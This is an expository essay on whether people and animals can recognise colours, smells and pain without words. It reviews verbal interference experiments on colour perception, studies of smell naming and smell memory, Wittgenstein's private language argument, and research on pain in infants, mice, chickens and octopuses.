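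This result supports Davidoff less strongly than it seems to, because participants had to remember the colour. Someone who remembers the word "green" can pick a green patch over a blue one, even if the word has no effect on how the colours look. Witthoft and Winawer (2003) therefore kept all the colours on the screen at once. People still made quicker decisions about colours from different categories. Verbal interference reduced this advantage, but spatial interference did not have the same effect.

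Their last experiment compared Russian and English speakers, and Jonathan Winawer and colleagues published a fuller version in 2007. Russian has separate everyday words for light blue ("goluboy") and dark blue ("siniy"), and none that covers both. Russian speakers were quicker to tell two blues apart when one was goluboy and the other siniy, but the advantage disappeared when they had to remember a string of digits. English speakers showed no advantage at that boundary. The comparison also deals with the problem of uneven steps, because both groups saw the same blues and an accidentally large step would have helped both.

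Aubrey Gilbert and colleagues (2006) compared how well people tell colours apart on each side of the visual field. What people see on the right goes first to the left hemisphere, which handles most language. Participants were better at telling blue from green than at telling two shades of one colour apart, but mainly when the target was on the right. The Psychologist reported that this advantage on the right disappeared during a verbal task but not during a spatial one.

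These experiments seem to show that people use colour words even while looking straight at the colours. Later results are more mixed. In *Is color "categorical perception" really perceptual?*, Pilling, Wiggett and colleagues (2003) got the same result as Roberson and Davidoff when they used the same design. But when participants could not predict which kind of interference was coming, the category effect remained despite verbal interference. Participants could also remember the colour's name even with the interference.

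One explanation is that people who knew a verbal task was coming did not bother to name the colour. This would support Roberson and Davidoff's view that names produce the effect, since the effect went away when people stopped using names. But it would undermine the assumption that verbal interference makes naming impossible. If people can keep a name in mind while reading words aloud, an effect that survives interference may still come from the name.

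Attempts to replicate the left-right difference and the Russian effect have had mixed results. Christoph Witzel and Karl Gegenfurtner looked for the left-right difference in a series of experiments in 2011 and did not find it. Jasna Martinovic and colleagues studied the Russian blues again in 2020 and stressed that language has a limited influence on how people tell colours apart.

In *Perceiving colour through a language lens*, Kapelle and Flecken (2025) report results from people who spoke both Lithuanian, which has two words for blue, and Norwegian, which has one. The participants showed a category effect when the interfering words were Lithuanian but not when they were Norwegian. This is hard to explain if interference simply blocks the Lithuanian colour words, because that should have removed the effect. Perhaps hearing or repeating Lithuanian made those words easier to retrieve.

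*Categorical Biases in Perceiving Spatial Relations* (Kranjec, Lupyan and Chatterjee, 2014) applied the method to positions in space. People saw two crosses side by side for a fifth of a second, each with a dot, and judged whether the dot was in the same place on both. Each quarter of a cross shaped like "×" has an obvious name, such as "above", while each quarter of a cross shaped like "+" needs two words, such as "above" and "left". In the first experiment, ten people were 3 points more accurate on the × crosses than on the + crosses when the dots were in different quarters, and 8.4 points less accurate when the dots were in the same quarter. So an obvious name went with both accentuation and assimilation.

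In the second experiment, 17 people did the task while remembering either a colour word or a complicated visual pattern. The effect of a good name was at least as large with the word as with the pattern. For different quarters, the gain was 6 points with the word and 3 with the pattern. For the same quarter, the loss was about 15 points with the word and 14 with the pattern. This suggests that the effect did not depend on silently saying "above", but remembering "violet" may not stop anyone from thinking "above", so the interference may have been too weak to block the relevant words.

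### How the test goes wrong

The simplest mistake is to give the participant the name. An experimenter who says "press the left key for blue" has supplied the label whose effect is being tested. A list of permitted answers can do the same. Kapelle and Flecken mention a study in which people who named colours freely gave turquoise its own category, but divided the same colours between green and blue when they could choose only from 11 names. An experimenter who used the 11 names to find the boundary would have counted some pairs that crossed from green to turquoise as pairs within green.

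Participants can still think of a category's name when the instructions leave it out. Someone who has to remember a colour patch for several seconds has a good reason to think "green". Showing the patches together removes most of that reason. Participants can also use other words, such as "the darker one" or "the colour of my car". The usual remedy is verbal interference, which works only to the extent that it blocks these words too.

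Doing two things at once is hard in itself, so interference can impair a task that does not involve language. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language and thought* (Perry and Lupyan, 2013) gives an example. An early study found that verbal interference disrupted people's understanding of others' false beliefs and non-verbal interference did not. When other researchers matched the two interfering tasks better for difficulty, both were about equally disruptive. Feinmann makes the same point about driving in *Language and Thought in the Motion Domain*. Talking on a phone can impair drivers as badly as alcohol does, but this does not show that driving depends on language.

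An uneven series produces a false category effect in anyone with normal eyes. If the step between patches 3 and 4 in the invented example had been twice as large as the others, people would have scored best on that pair even if they had no categories. An experimenter can reduce this risk by measuring the smallest difference people can see at each point in the series, testing speakers of a language with no boundary there, or making the pairs within a category further apart than the pairs across the boundary, as the researchers did for RDS.

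### What a sound interference study needs

These problems suggest six conditions:

1. The category effect appears in the same people without interference, on a series whose steps the experimenter has checked.
2. The experimenter shows that the interfering task really blocks the relevant name, for instance by asking participants afterwards which colour they saw.
3. Another group of trials uses a non-verbal interfering task, and the experimenter measures how hard each task is.
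4. Verbal interference reduces the advantage for pairs from different categories. A drop in accuracy on all pairs is not enough.
5. The experimenter varies whether participants can predict the interference, so that a decision not to use names does not look like an inability to use them.
6. The study has enough participants to detect a change in the category effect, and reports which languages they speak.

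Kranjec and colleagues meet the third condition better than most because they reported the difficulty of both memory tasks, which was unequal. On trials where the item to remember was a repeat, people were right 93% of the time with words and 87% with patterns. The verbal task was therefore easier, yet it lowered accuracy on the crosses more (to 69%, against 74% with patterns). This suggests that language helps people judge the crosses in some general way. Without the fourth condition, one might mistake that for evidence that people use the words "above" and "left".

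The published reviews give less reason for confidence. Nedergaard, Wallentin and Lupyan (2023), in *Verbal interference paradigms*, reviewed 101 studies on many kinds of thinking. Each study needed a control for either the main task or the interfering one, so a study could qualify without any non-verbal interference. They concluded that silent language probably helps people remember and sort things that have ready names. They found less evidence that it helps with things that are hard to name or that require attention to fine visual detail.

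De Livio, Gervasi and colleagues (2026), in *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks*, reviewed 147 studies from the past decade in which people repeated syllables, words or numbers. The studies differed in what people repeated, how fast, and whether they spoke aloud, whispered or only mouthed the words. Few explained these choices, and there was no agreed standard. Some did not report the language of the syllables. When participants repeat something silently, the experimenter cannot tell whether they are doing it, which makes the second condition very hard to meet.

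Kapelle and Flecken reviewed 72 papers on colour and looked closely at those that used verbal interference. Studies that required people to remember colours found fairly consistently that interference weakened the category effect, while studies with little to remember gave inconsistent results. The effect was weaker in most studies whose interfering task lasted several trials, but in only half of those whose task lasted one trial. Interfering tasks that required an active response also weakened the effect more often than passive ones.

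This pattern fits both the idea that people use colour words to remember colours and the idea that harder tasks take up more attention. Kapelle and Flecken say that the existing studies cannot separate these explanations. Very few studies used unpredictable interference, and their results conflicted. Samples were generally small, most papers did not report statistical power, and most interference studies did not report whether participants were bilingual. The review covers only published work, so it may miss failed attempts.

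There is therefore fairly good evidence that words help people remember colours, but only weak evidence that they change how people tell apart colours in plain view. Kapelle and Flecken propose that many laboratories run one large study together, using the same colours and varying the memory load, the predictability and the type of interference. The laboratories could also ask every participant to name the colour afterwards, which would show how often the interference had blocked the word.

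## Smell: recognising what one cannot name

After his stroke, the patient RDS could name about a third of the chromatic colours he saw. Healthy adults in Western countries do roughly as well with familiar smells. Huisman and Majid (2018), in *Psycholinguistic variables matter in odor naming*, asked 42 Dutch speakers to name 24 smells, including coffee, fish, cinnamon and turpentine, from dark jars with the contents hidden by cotton wool. People could sniff as often as they liked and give several answers, but they gave the right name 26.3% of the time.

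Most studies find somewhat higher rates of correct naming. In *Smell identification and the role of labels*, the philosopher Giulia Martina cites averages of 50% to 60% from experiments the psychologist William Cain published in 1979 and 1994, and of under 40% from two other groups. People name pictures of common objects almost without error.

These averages combine very different results for different smells. One of the groups Martina cites found that 71% of people could name cinnamon and orange, but 8% could name honey and 11% rosemary. The other found that 90% could name peppermint and almost nobody could name shoe polish. People often name branded products such as Johnson's baby powder more consistently than natural things, perhaps because a branded product always smells the same.

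People do much better if they can pick the name from a list. With four options, they are right more than three-quarters of the time, and sometimes every time if the smells are familiar. Some of this improvement comes from elimination, since a person who is sure that a smell is not tar, leather or popcorn can pick "banana" without recognising the smell.

### What people know without the name

Someone with an actor's name on the tip of the tongue often knows its first letter or length. People with a smell on the tip of the nose, who recognise it but can't name it, seem to know nothing like this about the missing word, and they are less likely to think of it later. They can say what sort of smell it is and where it is usually found, and some can say whether its source is edible. Studies from the 1970s and 1980s reported that people had a fair amount of this knowledge about the smell, but later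 studies reported very little. It is hard to say which are right, because researchers did not always check whether the answers were correct.

Huisman and Majid also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how edible something with each smell would be. Nineteen of the 24 smells came from food, but the average rating was only about 4. People gave a food the lowest rating about 13% of the time. These ratings combine named and unnamed smells, so they are a rough guide, but they suggest that people are often unsure whether they are smelling food.

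People are better at matching smells than at naming them. In *A Time-Based Account of the Perception of Odor Objects and Valences*, participants smelled two odours in a row and judged either whether both belonged to the same category or whether the second was more pleasant. They were faster and more accurate at judging the category. They did not have to name the odours aloud, but they may have done so silently.

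### Remembering a smell with and without its name

According to *A review on the neural bases of episodic odor memory*, Engen and Ross led the first study of recognition memory for smells, in the early 1970s. People recognised smells less well than pictures after a short delay (about 73% correct), but they forgot very little over the long term. Many researchers took this to mean that people store smells whole, without the help of words.

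In 1984 Rabin and Cain tested whether naming a smell helps people recognise it later. They asked people to name 20 everyday smells, such as chocolate and leather. Up to a week later, the participants smelled them again among other smells, said which they had smelled before, and tried to name them again. They were best at recognising smells they gave the same name both times. But even when they had named a smell wrongly or inconsistently, they recognised it more often than they would have by guessing.

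Frank, Rybalsky and colleagues (2011), in *Odor Recognition Memory as a Function of Odor-Naming Performance*, ran a similar test with a shorter delay and found a much sharper difference. In their first experiment, 50 students named nine smells, waited ten minutes, then named 18 smells and said which ones they had smelled earlier. Half chose each name from four options, and the rest came up with their own. Over the first three experiments, which used 200 students, people correctly judged whether a smell was old on 93% of the trials where they had named it correctly or consistently, and on 54% of the other trials, where guessing would give 50%.

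In a fourth experiment, the researchers told half of the students whether each of their first names was right, and supplied the correct name if it was not. This is how many of the old smells the students recognised:

| First name | Second name | No feedback | Feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Wrong | 9 of 35 | 8 of 30 |
| Wrong | Right | 5 of 35 | 55 of 56 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 of 27 | 9 of 19 |
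| Right | Right | 152 of 153 | 144 of 145 |

Students who got no feedback, and who named a smell wrongly the first time and rightly the second, recognised it in only 5 of 35 cases, far worse than guessing. They may have relied on the name. A student who said "soap" the first time and "lemon" the second could conclude that there had been no lemon before. Another explanation, from Frank and colleagues, is that people tend to answer "new" when they cannot place a smell. They think this habit may also have made Rabin and Cain's participants look better at remembering unnamed smells than they were, because "new" is the right answer for every new smell.

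Frank and colleagues do not think that the word itself improves memory. In their view, naming and remembering both depend on matching the smell to a stored record of it, which includes the objects and settings that go with it. Three of their results support this:

- Offering a list of names at only one of the two stages did not help people remember.
- Students who thought of their own names were right 74% of the time, about the same as people in earlier experiments who had not named anything.
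- When students gave the same wrong name twice, they recognised the smell 58 times out of 61. When they gave two different wrong names, they recognised it 43 times out of 82.

Giving a smell the same name each time, even a wrong one, is a good sign that someone has recognised it, but the name may not be the reason they did.

These experiments probably overstate how much people rely on names. The researchers chose smells that were easy to name, and most groups had names in front of them. Other researchers have found better memory for hard-to-name smells. In one experiment people remembered about 80% of them after 12 seconds. In another, people at first recognised both the smells they had named correctly and those they had named wrongly, but after a week they recognised only the correctly named ones. People's ability to recognise an unnamed smell after several days is therefore less certain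 than Engen and Ross's result suggests.

People may always have a word in memory for a familiar smell. Jehl, Royet and Holley (1997), in *Role of verbal encoding in short- and long-term odor recognition*, tried to avoid this by using 20 chemicals with unfamiliar smells. They divided 100 people into five equal groups. Three groups learned names for the smells over two days. One learned what each chemical smelled like (such as "rose"), one made up its own names, and one learned simplified chemical names. A fourth group smelled the chemicals just as often but in silence, and the fifth had no practice.

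A week later, everyone smelled ten of the chemicals. After another 20 minutes or 24 hours, they smelled all 20 and said which ones had been in the set of ten. After 20 minutes, the group with names like "rose" did best. After a day, people who had used names like "rose" or made up their own did better than those who had practised in silence or with chemical names. Average scores were 64% lower after a day than after 20 minutes for the silent group, 31% lower for the group with names like "rose" and 2% lower for the group that made up names.

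A lack of names alone does not explain why the silent group did worse after a day, because the group with no practice had no names either and also did better. Jehl and colleagues suspect that the silent group had trouble telling whether they had smelled something in the test or in the previous week's practice. If so, the names helped people remember when they had met a smell, which takes more than recognising it. Silent practice can help when the delay is short. *The impact of expertise in olfaction* describes an experiment in which people who had only smelled the odours beforehand made fewer false recognitions.

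The people who learned names also show how weakly words attach to smells. A week after training, they could still list 15 to 19 of the 20 names, depending on the group, but they gave the right name to fewer than 10 of the 20 smells, down from about 17 during training.

Linking a smell to a personal memory can also help people recognise it. Jehl and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment by Lyman and McDaniel in which some people gave each smell a name and a definition, and others connected it with an episode from their lives. A week later, both groups recognised the smells better than people who had pictured the source or done nothing special. The woman who associated cloves with her grandmother's house may already have had much of the benefit of a name.

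### Holding a nameless smell in mind

Names seem to matter little for remembering a smell over a few seconds. In *A Specialized Odor Memory Buffer in Primary Olfactory Cortex*, Zelano, Montag and colleagues (2009) first asked people to name a set of smells and rate how hard they were to name. The researchers then sorted the smells into nameable and unnameable separately for each person. In a brain scanner, ten people sniffed a smell, waited 5 or 10 seconds, sniffed again, and said whether the two smells were the same.

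The ten participants were right between 65% and 75% of the time, and did not do significantly better with nameable smells, though ten people are too few to rule out a modest difference. The brain scans showed a clearer difference. Activity lasted longer in language areas at the front of the left hemisphere while people remembered a nameable smell, and in the primary olfactory cortex, the first part of the cortex to process smells, while they remembered an unnameable one. Afterwards, participants said they had remembered the word when they had one and had otherwise tried to hold on to the smell.

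The study by Zelano and colleagues is the best evidence here that people can remember a smell without its name, because the brain activity and the reports agree. However, the "unnameable" smells were only hard to name, and everyone had tried to name each one before the scan. Zelano and colleagues acknowledge that people may have used a looser verbal description, such as the type of smell.

According to *A "Misfit" Theory of Spontaneous Conscious Odor Perception (MITSCOP)*, most studies of smell memory fail to separate memory for the smell from memory for its name. One remedy is to test people with smells that they would call by the same name but can still tell apart, such as two brands of orange juice, so that remembering the word "orange" doesn't help. The same method would work for the woman in the kitchen, since remembering the phrase "that Christmas smell" would not help her work out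 which of two jars of cloves she had smelled yesterday.

### When a "wrong" name is right

All the naming rates depend on which answers count as correct. In a 1987 study of a lemon-scented scratch-and-sniff card, 12 people answered "lemon". Others said citrus fruit, orange, a lemon-scented furniture polish, pine, or a scented marker pen. An experimenter who accepts only "lemon" would mark all of those wrong.

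Cain divided wrong names into near misses, such as "grapefruit" for orange, and far misses. Far misses included answers that were too general ("spice" for garlic) and ones that were simply mistaken ("cheese" for machine oil). He later regretted the term "far miss", because these answers often contain useful information. Martina goes further and argues that many of them are correct:

1. English has few words that are only for smells, so speakers describe a smell by comparing it to things that smell that way.
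2. Someone who calls a perfume's smell "lavender" means that it smells like lavender, not that there is any lavender in it.
3. One smell can resemble several things. Eugenol, for example, is found in both cloves and dental fillings.
4. So "clove" and "dentist" can both be correct names for the smell of eugenol, and someone who says "dentist" may have identified it.

Martina thinks the usual figures underestimate how well people identify smells, but she does not accept every answer as correct. Machine oil does not smell enough like cheese, and "spice" may be too vague. In one 2019 study, counting near misses as correct raised the rate from 37.59% to 58.75%, although people would still be much worse at naming smells than pictures.

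Martina's argument works well for identifying what a smell is like and less well for identifying where it comes from. A woman who smells cloves at a cupboard and answers "dentist" has recognised the smell but has not worked out that it comes from cloves. The chapter *Knowing what we smell* attributes poor naming to a failure to identify the source. Martina replies that most experiments do not test this, because the name they count as correct is often not the name of the source. In one study, the correct answer for a pure chemical was "mushroom".

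Frank and colleagues found that the link between naming and memory became weaker when they counted looser answers as correct. This is a reason for caution, because the link should have stayed about as strong if people who gave near misses had recognised the smells just as well. They also found that giving a smell the same wrong name twice goes with good memory for it. This suggests that asking people to name each smell twice and checking whether the answers match is a better method than deciding in advance which names to accept. A French study that did this found that people repeated the names they had come up with about as often as they picked the expected name from a list of 72.

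If Martina is right, however, the figures overstate how many smells are nameless, and there are fewer examples of people recognising something without a word for it. Moss, Miles and colleagues (2016), in *Odorant Normative Data for Use in Olfactory Memory Experiments*, make a similar point about memory research. Someone who remembers a smell as "swimming pool" may be remembering words, even if the experimenter wanted "chlorine". A smell should count as unnamed only if the answer is as vague as "nice". By that standard, many studies of unnamed smells have used smells that people did have names for, though not the official ones.

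### Jahai speakers and trained noses

Some languages have words that describe a smell without naming its source. *What Makes a Better Smeller?* (Majid, Speed and colleagues, 2017) describes two of them, Jahai and Maniq, which are spoken by small groups of hunter-gatherers in the rainforests of the Malay Peninsula. Each has between 12 and 15 such words. Jahai speakers use one word for the smell shared by shrimp paste, rubber sap, tigers and rotten meat, and another for that of flowers, perfume, durian fruit and the bearcat, a mammal. A third covers petrol, smoke and bat droppings.

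Asifa Majid and Niclas Burenhult found in experiments published in 2014 that Jahai speakers named smells as well as they named colours, and much better than English speakers did. This refutes the idea that smells cannot be put into words. But the results cannot be compared directly with the percentages for Western adults, because a Dutch participant had to say "cinnamon", while a Jahai speaker who uses the word for fragrant things has classified a smell without naming its source. Some researchers also point out that Jahai speakers are still worse at naming smells than Western adults are at naming colours.

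Experts in Western countries and elsewhere can name smells better than other people, though mostly smells from their own field. Martina discusses wine tasters and Iranian herbalists, who do better at this than untrained people who often meet the same smells. These experts practise talking about smells as well as smelling them. Early in their training, sommelier students are better than others at identifying smells, but no better at detecting them or telling them apart.

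It is less clear that experts remember smells better because they have words for them. *Exploring the nature of wine expertise* (Parr, White and Heatherbell, 2004) followed up an earlier study in which wine experts had recognised smells better than novices. Frank and colleagues list both studies among those that found no link between naming and memory. They suspect such studies found none because they compared people's average scores, which can hide a link that shows up from one smell to the next.

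### Nose, brain or culture?

People's difficulty in naming smells is probably not due to a poor sense of smell. People can detect many substances at very low concentrations and tell a huge number of smells apart, although estimates in the trillions are controversial. Many human smell receptor genes no longer work, but humans are about as sensitive to smells as other primates. Sensitivity does differ between populations, and the Tsimane', who farm and forage in Bolivia, can detect a smell at lower concentrations than Germans can. But detecting and naming smells are different abilities, and sommelier students get better at naming smells without becoming more sensitive to them.

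The difficulty in naming smells more plausibly comes from the brain. Some researchers think that the connections between smell and language areas are too weak, and others that they are too direct, so that smells reach the language system before the brain has processed them enough. The people in Jehl and colleagues' study who remembered the names but could not match them to the smells fit the first idea. Huisman and Majid reply that weak connections may be the result of rarely talking about smells. Brain scans of Western adults cannot settle this, since they all grew up rarely talking about smells.

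Culture explains part of the difference. Western children practise colour words from an early age but get little practice with smells. Brief training with feedback improves people's naming more than just smelling the odours does. Huisman and Majid found that how common the word is also matters. On their first try, participants correctly named 25.2% of smells with common Dutch names and 17.0% of those with rare names, even though they rated the smells with rare names as more familiar. But 25.2% is still low, so rare words cannot be the main problem.

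The Jahai results show that the human brain does not prevent people from naming smells. Language may not be the only reason Jahai speakers do this more easily than English speakers, because they also depend on smell more in their daily lives. A better test would be to train English speakers intensively in a small set of smell words and see whether they come to name smells as easily as they name colours.

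### Reasoning with an unnamed smell

The evidence on unnamed smells is strongest for telling them apart and for remembering them for a few seconds. It is weaker for remembering them longer. Most of the memory experiments used the same chemical or product for learning and for testing, so unlike the test with a new packet of cloves, they did not show that people remembered the kind of smell, not just the particular one.

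None of these experiments tested whether people can reason with a smell they cannot name. An experiment could do this with two unfamiliar smells that people would describe in the same words. Participants would learn that one is present whenever a machine is working properly, and the other whenever it is about to fail. They would then enter a room with neither smell and have to work out that the machine is off. To do so, they would have to think about smells that were not there, and a phrase such as "that oily smell" would not distinguish the two.

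## Pain: recognising it without words

An adult who cannot name a smell can fall back on other words, such as "that Christmas smell". A newborn or a chicken in pain has no words at all. Pain also seems harder to check than a smell, because a friend can sniff the same jar of cloves but cannot feel someone else's toothache. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), starting at section 243, Ludwig Wittgenstein asked how words for sensations get their meaning.

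### Wittgenstein's argument

Wittgenstein suggests that pain words grow out of crying. A child hurts himself and cries, and adults teach him to say "ow" and later "it hurts". The words replace the crying and do not describe it. Hauptli (2012) points out in *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* that Wittgenstein offers this as one way words could refer to sensations, not the only way.

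He then asks whether there could be a language whose words refer to sensations that only the speaker can know. A diary in a secret code would not count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, someone else could in principle decipher the code, whereas nobody else could ever learn the words Wittgenstein has in mind. The argument against such a language runs roughly as follows:

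1. A man has a sensation with no outward expression, so nobody else can know when he has it.
2. He concentrates on it, writes "S" in his diary, and means to write "S" again whenever it comes back.
3. The next time he writes "S", he makes a true or false statement only if "S" already has a meaning.
4. If "S" means whatever he is feeling now, he cannot be wrong, so he is not stating anything.
5. If "S" means the sensation he named before, his first entry must have given "S" a meaning. But concentrating on a feeling while making a mark does not settle what will count as the same feeling later.
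6. So nothing separates using "S" correctly from seeming to, and "S" is not a word.

Wittgenstein concludes that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", which means that we cannot talk about "right" here. The fifth step depends on a point he makes just before the diary example. He imagines a child genius who invents a name for toothache, and replies that naming something takes a great deal of preparation. Someone who learns the word "pain" already knows, for example, that it names a sensation and not a colour or a part of the body, but the man with the diary has no such background for "S".

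Many readers have taken the argument to be that the man might forget what the first sensation was like and write "S" for a different one. Critics replied that people can misremember public things too. The philosopher Anthony Kenny answered that the man's problem is remembering what "S" means, not applying it correctly each time. The Stanford Encyclopedia denies that the argument rests on doubts about memory at all, because if the first entry gave "S" no meaning, there is nothing for the man to remember or forget. That reading is controversial, as is every other reading of these passages.

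The man could try to check one memory against another. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the same newspaper to confirm a headline. In section 270 he changes the example so that the man finds his blood pressure rises whenever he writes "S". The sign now has a use, but one that other people can learn too.

### Having pain, recognising it and speaking of it

The argument does not deny that wordless creatures have pain. Wittgenstein's story about the crying child makes sense only if the child is in pain before he has the word. When an imagined critic accuses him of treating the sensation as nothing, he answers "Not at all". (Whether learning a label changes how a sensation feels is a separate question, which researchers have tested with heat and breathlessness.)

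The argument is mainly about speaking of pain, but it may extend to recognising it. Kenny pointed out that the argument applies even if the inner record is not a language. If the man writes nothing and only has a feeling of "that again", one can still ask what would make the feeling right or wrong. On the Stanford Encyclopedia's reading, Wittgenstein held that people could not form concepts at all unless they largely agreed in how they react to things. Williams (2024), in *The Bridge from Language to Mind*, concludes from the same part of Wittgenstein's book that ordinary language is necessary to the human mind. This is close to Sellars's view that awareness of kinds depends on language.

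Neither reading rules out wordless recognition of pain in a baby or a chicken. The man with the diary has a problem because nothing outside him bears on whether he is right. A lame chicken has a bad leg and a limp, and it may learn which food makes walking easier. If it keeps choosing the food that does not help, observers can see its mistake. One could fairly object that this standard of correctness belongs to the observer and not to the chicken. But that objection requires more than recognition, because the chicken would have to understand that it could be wrong, as Davidson required of believers.

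Murat Aydede distinguishes having a sensation from having a concept of it in *Does the IASP definition of pain need updating?*, since someone can taste something without being able to recognise or categorise the taste. Aydede adds that there is no sharp line between sensing and thinking. Evidence from creatures without speech may therefore show only that they react to harm, or it may show that they recognise pain as a kind (for example, by treating a burn and a bruise as the same sort of thing) or even reason with that category.

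### Newborns

A reaction can be very selective without showing recognition. *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, by Schnell, Browning and colleagues, describes an experiment in which severed octopus arms pulled away from pinches, acid and fresh water, but not from gentle touch or seawater. The arms did this with no brain attached, so the same selectivity in a newborn is not yet evidence that it recognises pain.

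Fabrizi, Slater and colleagues (2011), in *A Shift in Sensory Processing that Enables the Developing Human Brain*, studied 46 infants in a London hospital, aged 28 to 45 weeks counting from the start of pregnancy. The infants needed a blood test, for which a nurse or doctor pricks the heel with a small blade called a lance. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp during the prick and when they tapped the same heel with a rubber-headed hammer.

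In full-term infants, touch produced a brief wave of activity within 300 milliseconds. The lance also produced a second wave, between 300 and 700 milliseconds, which touch did not. In preterm infants, both touch and the lance mostly set off a burst of activity across much of the brain. Such bursts also occur spontaneously. The table shows how often each response occurred in 30 recordings from each group.

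| Response | Preterm | Full-term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Burst with no stimulus | 13% | 10% |
| Burst after touch | 27% | 10% |
| Burst after the lance | 57% | 13% |
| Touch wave | 7% | 30% |
| Lance-specific wave | 33% | 63% |

Fabrizi and colleagues put the change from bursts to specific waves at 35 to 37 weeks, just before a baby would normally be born. They think the preterm infants had more bursts after the lance because it was stronger, not because their brains had identified it as a different kind of stimulus.

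The study shows that a brain near full term reacts differently to touch and to injury, which is probably necessary for recognising pain but far from sufficient. The lance-specific wave is not evidence of recognition, since infants were awake in only 12 of the 29 recordings that contained it. The study also does not establish that babies begin to feel pain at 35 weeks. A third of the preterm recordings already had the wave, and more than a third of the full-term ones lacked it. The researchers compared different infants at different ages, and followed only three of them over time.

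In the 1980s, surgeons often operated on premature babies with very little pain relief. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues published a randomised trial of 16 premature babies having surgery to close a blood vessel near the heart. All received nitrous oxide and a drug that stopped them moving, and half also received the strong painkiller fentanyl. The babies without fentanyl had much larger rises in stress hormones and more complications afterwards.

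This too was a reaction, and it doesn't prove pain by itself. Schnell and colleagues leave stress responses out of their criteria for animals because stress can occur without pain and pain without stress. But the trial gave doctors a strong reason to use fentanyl, regardless of what the babies could recognise. The drug used to paralyse the babies had also removed most of the signs that could have shown they were in pain.

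### Mice, chickens and octopuses

Dale Langford and colleagues published a scale for scoring pain in the faces of mice in 2010. They filmed mice for 30 minutes before and 30 minutes after an injection of dilute acid into the belly, which makes mice writhe. Experts on human faces then picked out five signs of pain:

- narrowed or tightly shut eyes
- a bulge on the bridge of the nose
- bulging cheeks
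- ears pulled back and apart
- whiskers that move back or stand on end

The first three also occur in people. A scorer gives each sign 0, 1 or 2. After an hour of training, seven students judged photographs of mouse heads without knowing which were taken after the injection. They correctly identified the photographs from after the injection 72% of the time on average, and over 97% of the time with sharper video. These results don't confirm what the mouse felt.

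Other results make it more likely that the faces are related to pain. Scores rose with the dose of a drug that inflames the bladder, and morphine lowered them. Morphine had no effect on the faces of mice that had not received the bladder drug. In four mice, the researchers damaged part of the insula, a brain area linked to the unpleasantness of pain in people. These mice grimaced less after the acid but writhed as much as before, which suggests that the face reflects how bad the pain is for the mouse and not only irritation in its belly.

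The grimace is still a reaction, and it doesn't show whether a mouse groups one pain with another. Only the students in the study sorted anything into "pain" and "no pain".

Chickens raised for meat often go lame because they grow so fast. In *Effect of carprofen on lameness in broiler chickens*, researchers timed birds on an obstacle course. Sound birds took about 11 seconds with or without the painkiller carprofen. Lame birds took about 34 seconds without it and 18 seconds with it.

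Danbury and colleagues (2000), in *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens*, let birds choose between two feeds of different colours, one of which contained the drug. Lame birds chose more of the drugged feed than sound birds did, and the lamer the bird, the larger the share of drugged feed it chose. A pleasant taste would not explain why the lamest birds chose it most. Most likely, they had learned which colour of feed made them feel better.

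This is more than a reflex, since no reflex connects a sore leg with the colour of food. But a bird could learn it by linking one colour with relief from one lasting discomfort, without having a general category of pain.

Robyn Crook used a similar idea with octopuses in 2021. She tested 29 pygmy octopuses, in groups of seven or eight, in a tank with a spotted chamber at one end and a striped one at the other. The procedure took two days:

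1. Each octopus explored the tank for 15 minutes, and a computer recorded which chamber it preferred.
2. The next day, Crook sedated the octopus lightly and injected one arm with either dilute acid or salt water.
3. After it had recovered, she shut it in the chamber it preferred for 20 minutes.
4. Some octopuses then had an injection of lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, at the same spot, and spent 20 minutes in the other chamber.
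5. Five or six hours later, each octopus could go where it liked.

Octopuses given acid avoided the chamber they had originally preferred, while those given only salt water did not change their preference. Octopuses given acid and then lidocaine came to prefer the chamber where the lidocaine had worked. Lidocaine had no such effect on octopuses that had not been given acid, so the drug was not pleasant in itself.

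The octopus received the injection outside the tank, at least 15 minutes before it entered the chamber. To learn to avoid the chamber, it had to link the chamber with a state that was still going on, not with the needle.

Schnell and colleagues accept the avoidance result but note that the second half of the experiment lacked a group that received acid, then salt water instead of lidocaine, and then 20 minutes in the other chamber. An octopus that has learned to avoid one end of a tank will spend more time at the other end even if nothing good happened there. Schnell and colleagues therefore have only medium confidence that octopuses value pain relief, but very high confidence that they protect injured parts of their bodies. After the acid injection, the octopuses in Crook's study groomed the spot with their beaks and stripped off a patch of skin. Octopuses in earlier studies groomed pinched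 or cut arms but never stripped the skin, so octopuses seem to respond differently to different injuries.

Neither experiment tested a second kind of pain. A researcher could train lame chickens to choose the drugged feed, then see whether the same birds choose it at once when their legs are sound but their beaks are sore. To choose it at once, the birds would have to treat the two pains as the same kind of thing, at least as far as the remedy goes. The beaks would have to become sore after the training, since otherwise the birds could learn separately that the feed helps with each pain. A similar test on octopuses could use acid and a pinch.

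None of these studies tested reasoning about pain. The closest case in Schnell and colleagues' review is cuttlefish that learned to attack crabs from behind after crabs had pinched them. The cuttlefish might have worked out that a crab can't pinch what is behind it, but trial and error would produce the same behaviour.

### How speech left the definition

The International Association for the Study of Pain wrote its 1979 definition partly to protect patients who could speak and had chronic pain, but had no injury that doctors could find. Doctors tended to conclude that these patients were imagining the pain. To cover them, the committee added "or described in terms of such damage" after "associated with actual or potential tissue damage". In a note, it wrote that people learn to apply the word "pain" through injuries early in life.

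Anand, who had led the trial with premature babies, and the psychologist Kenneth Craig objected in 1996 that the definition "does not apply to living organisms that are incapable of self-report". Their examples were infants, people with dementia, people in comas and all animals. If pain required speech by definition, there would be no point in asking whether a newborn was in pain.

Aydede thinks the objection depends on reading "or" as "and". An experience only had to meet one of the two conditions, and a newborn with a cut heel meets the first without describing anything. According to Aydede, the second condition did not require a description either, but meant that an experience can be pain if it is like the pain of an injury.

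Aydede is right about the logic, but the literal wording still did not cover a creature that can't speak and has no injury. Langford and colleagues found a possible example. Mice with a gene mutation that causes severe migraine in people showed a pain face even though nobody had hurt them, and a migraine drug prevented it. If the mice had headaches, their pain was not clearly associated with damage, and they could not describe it.

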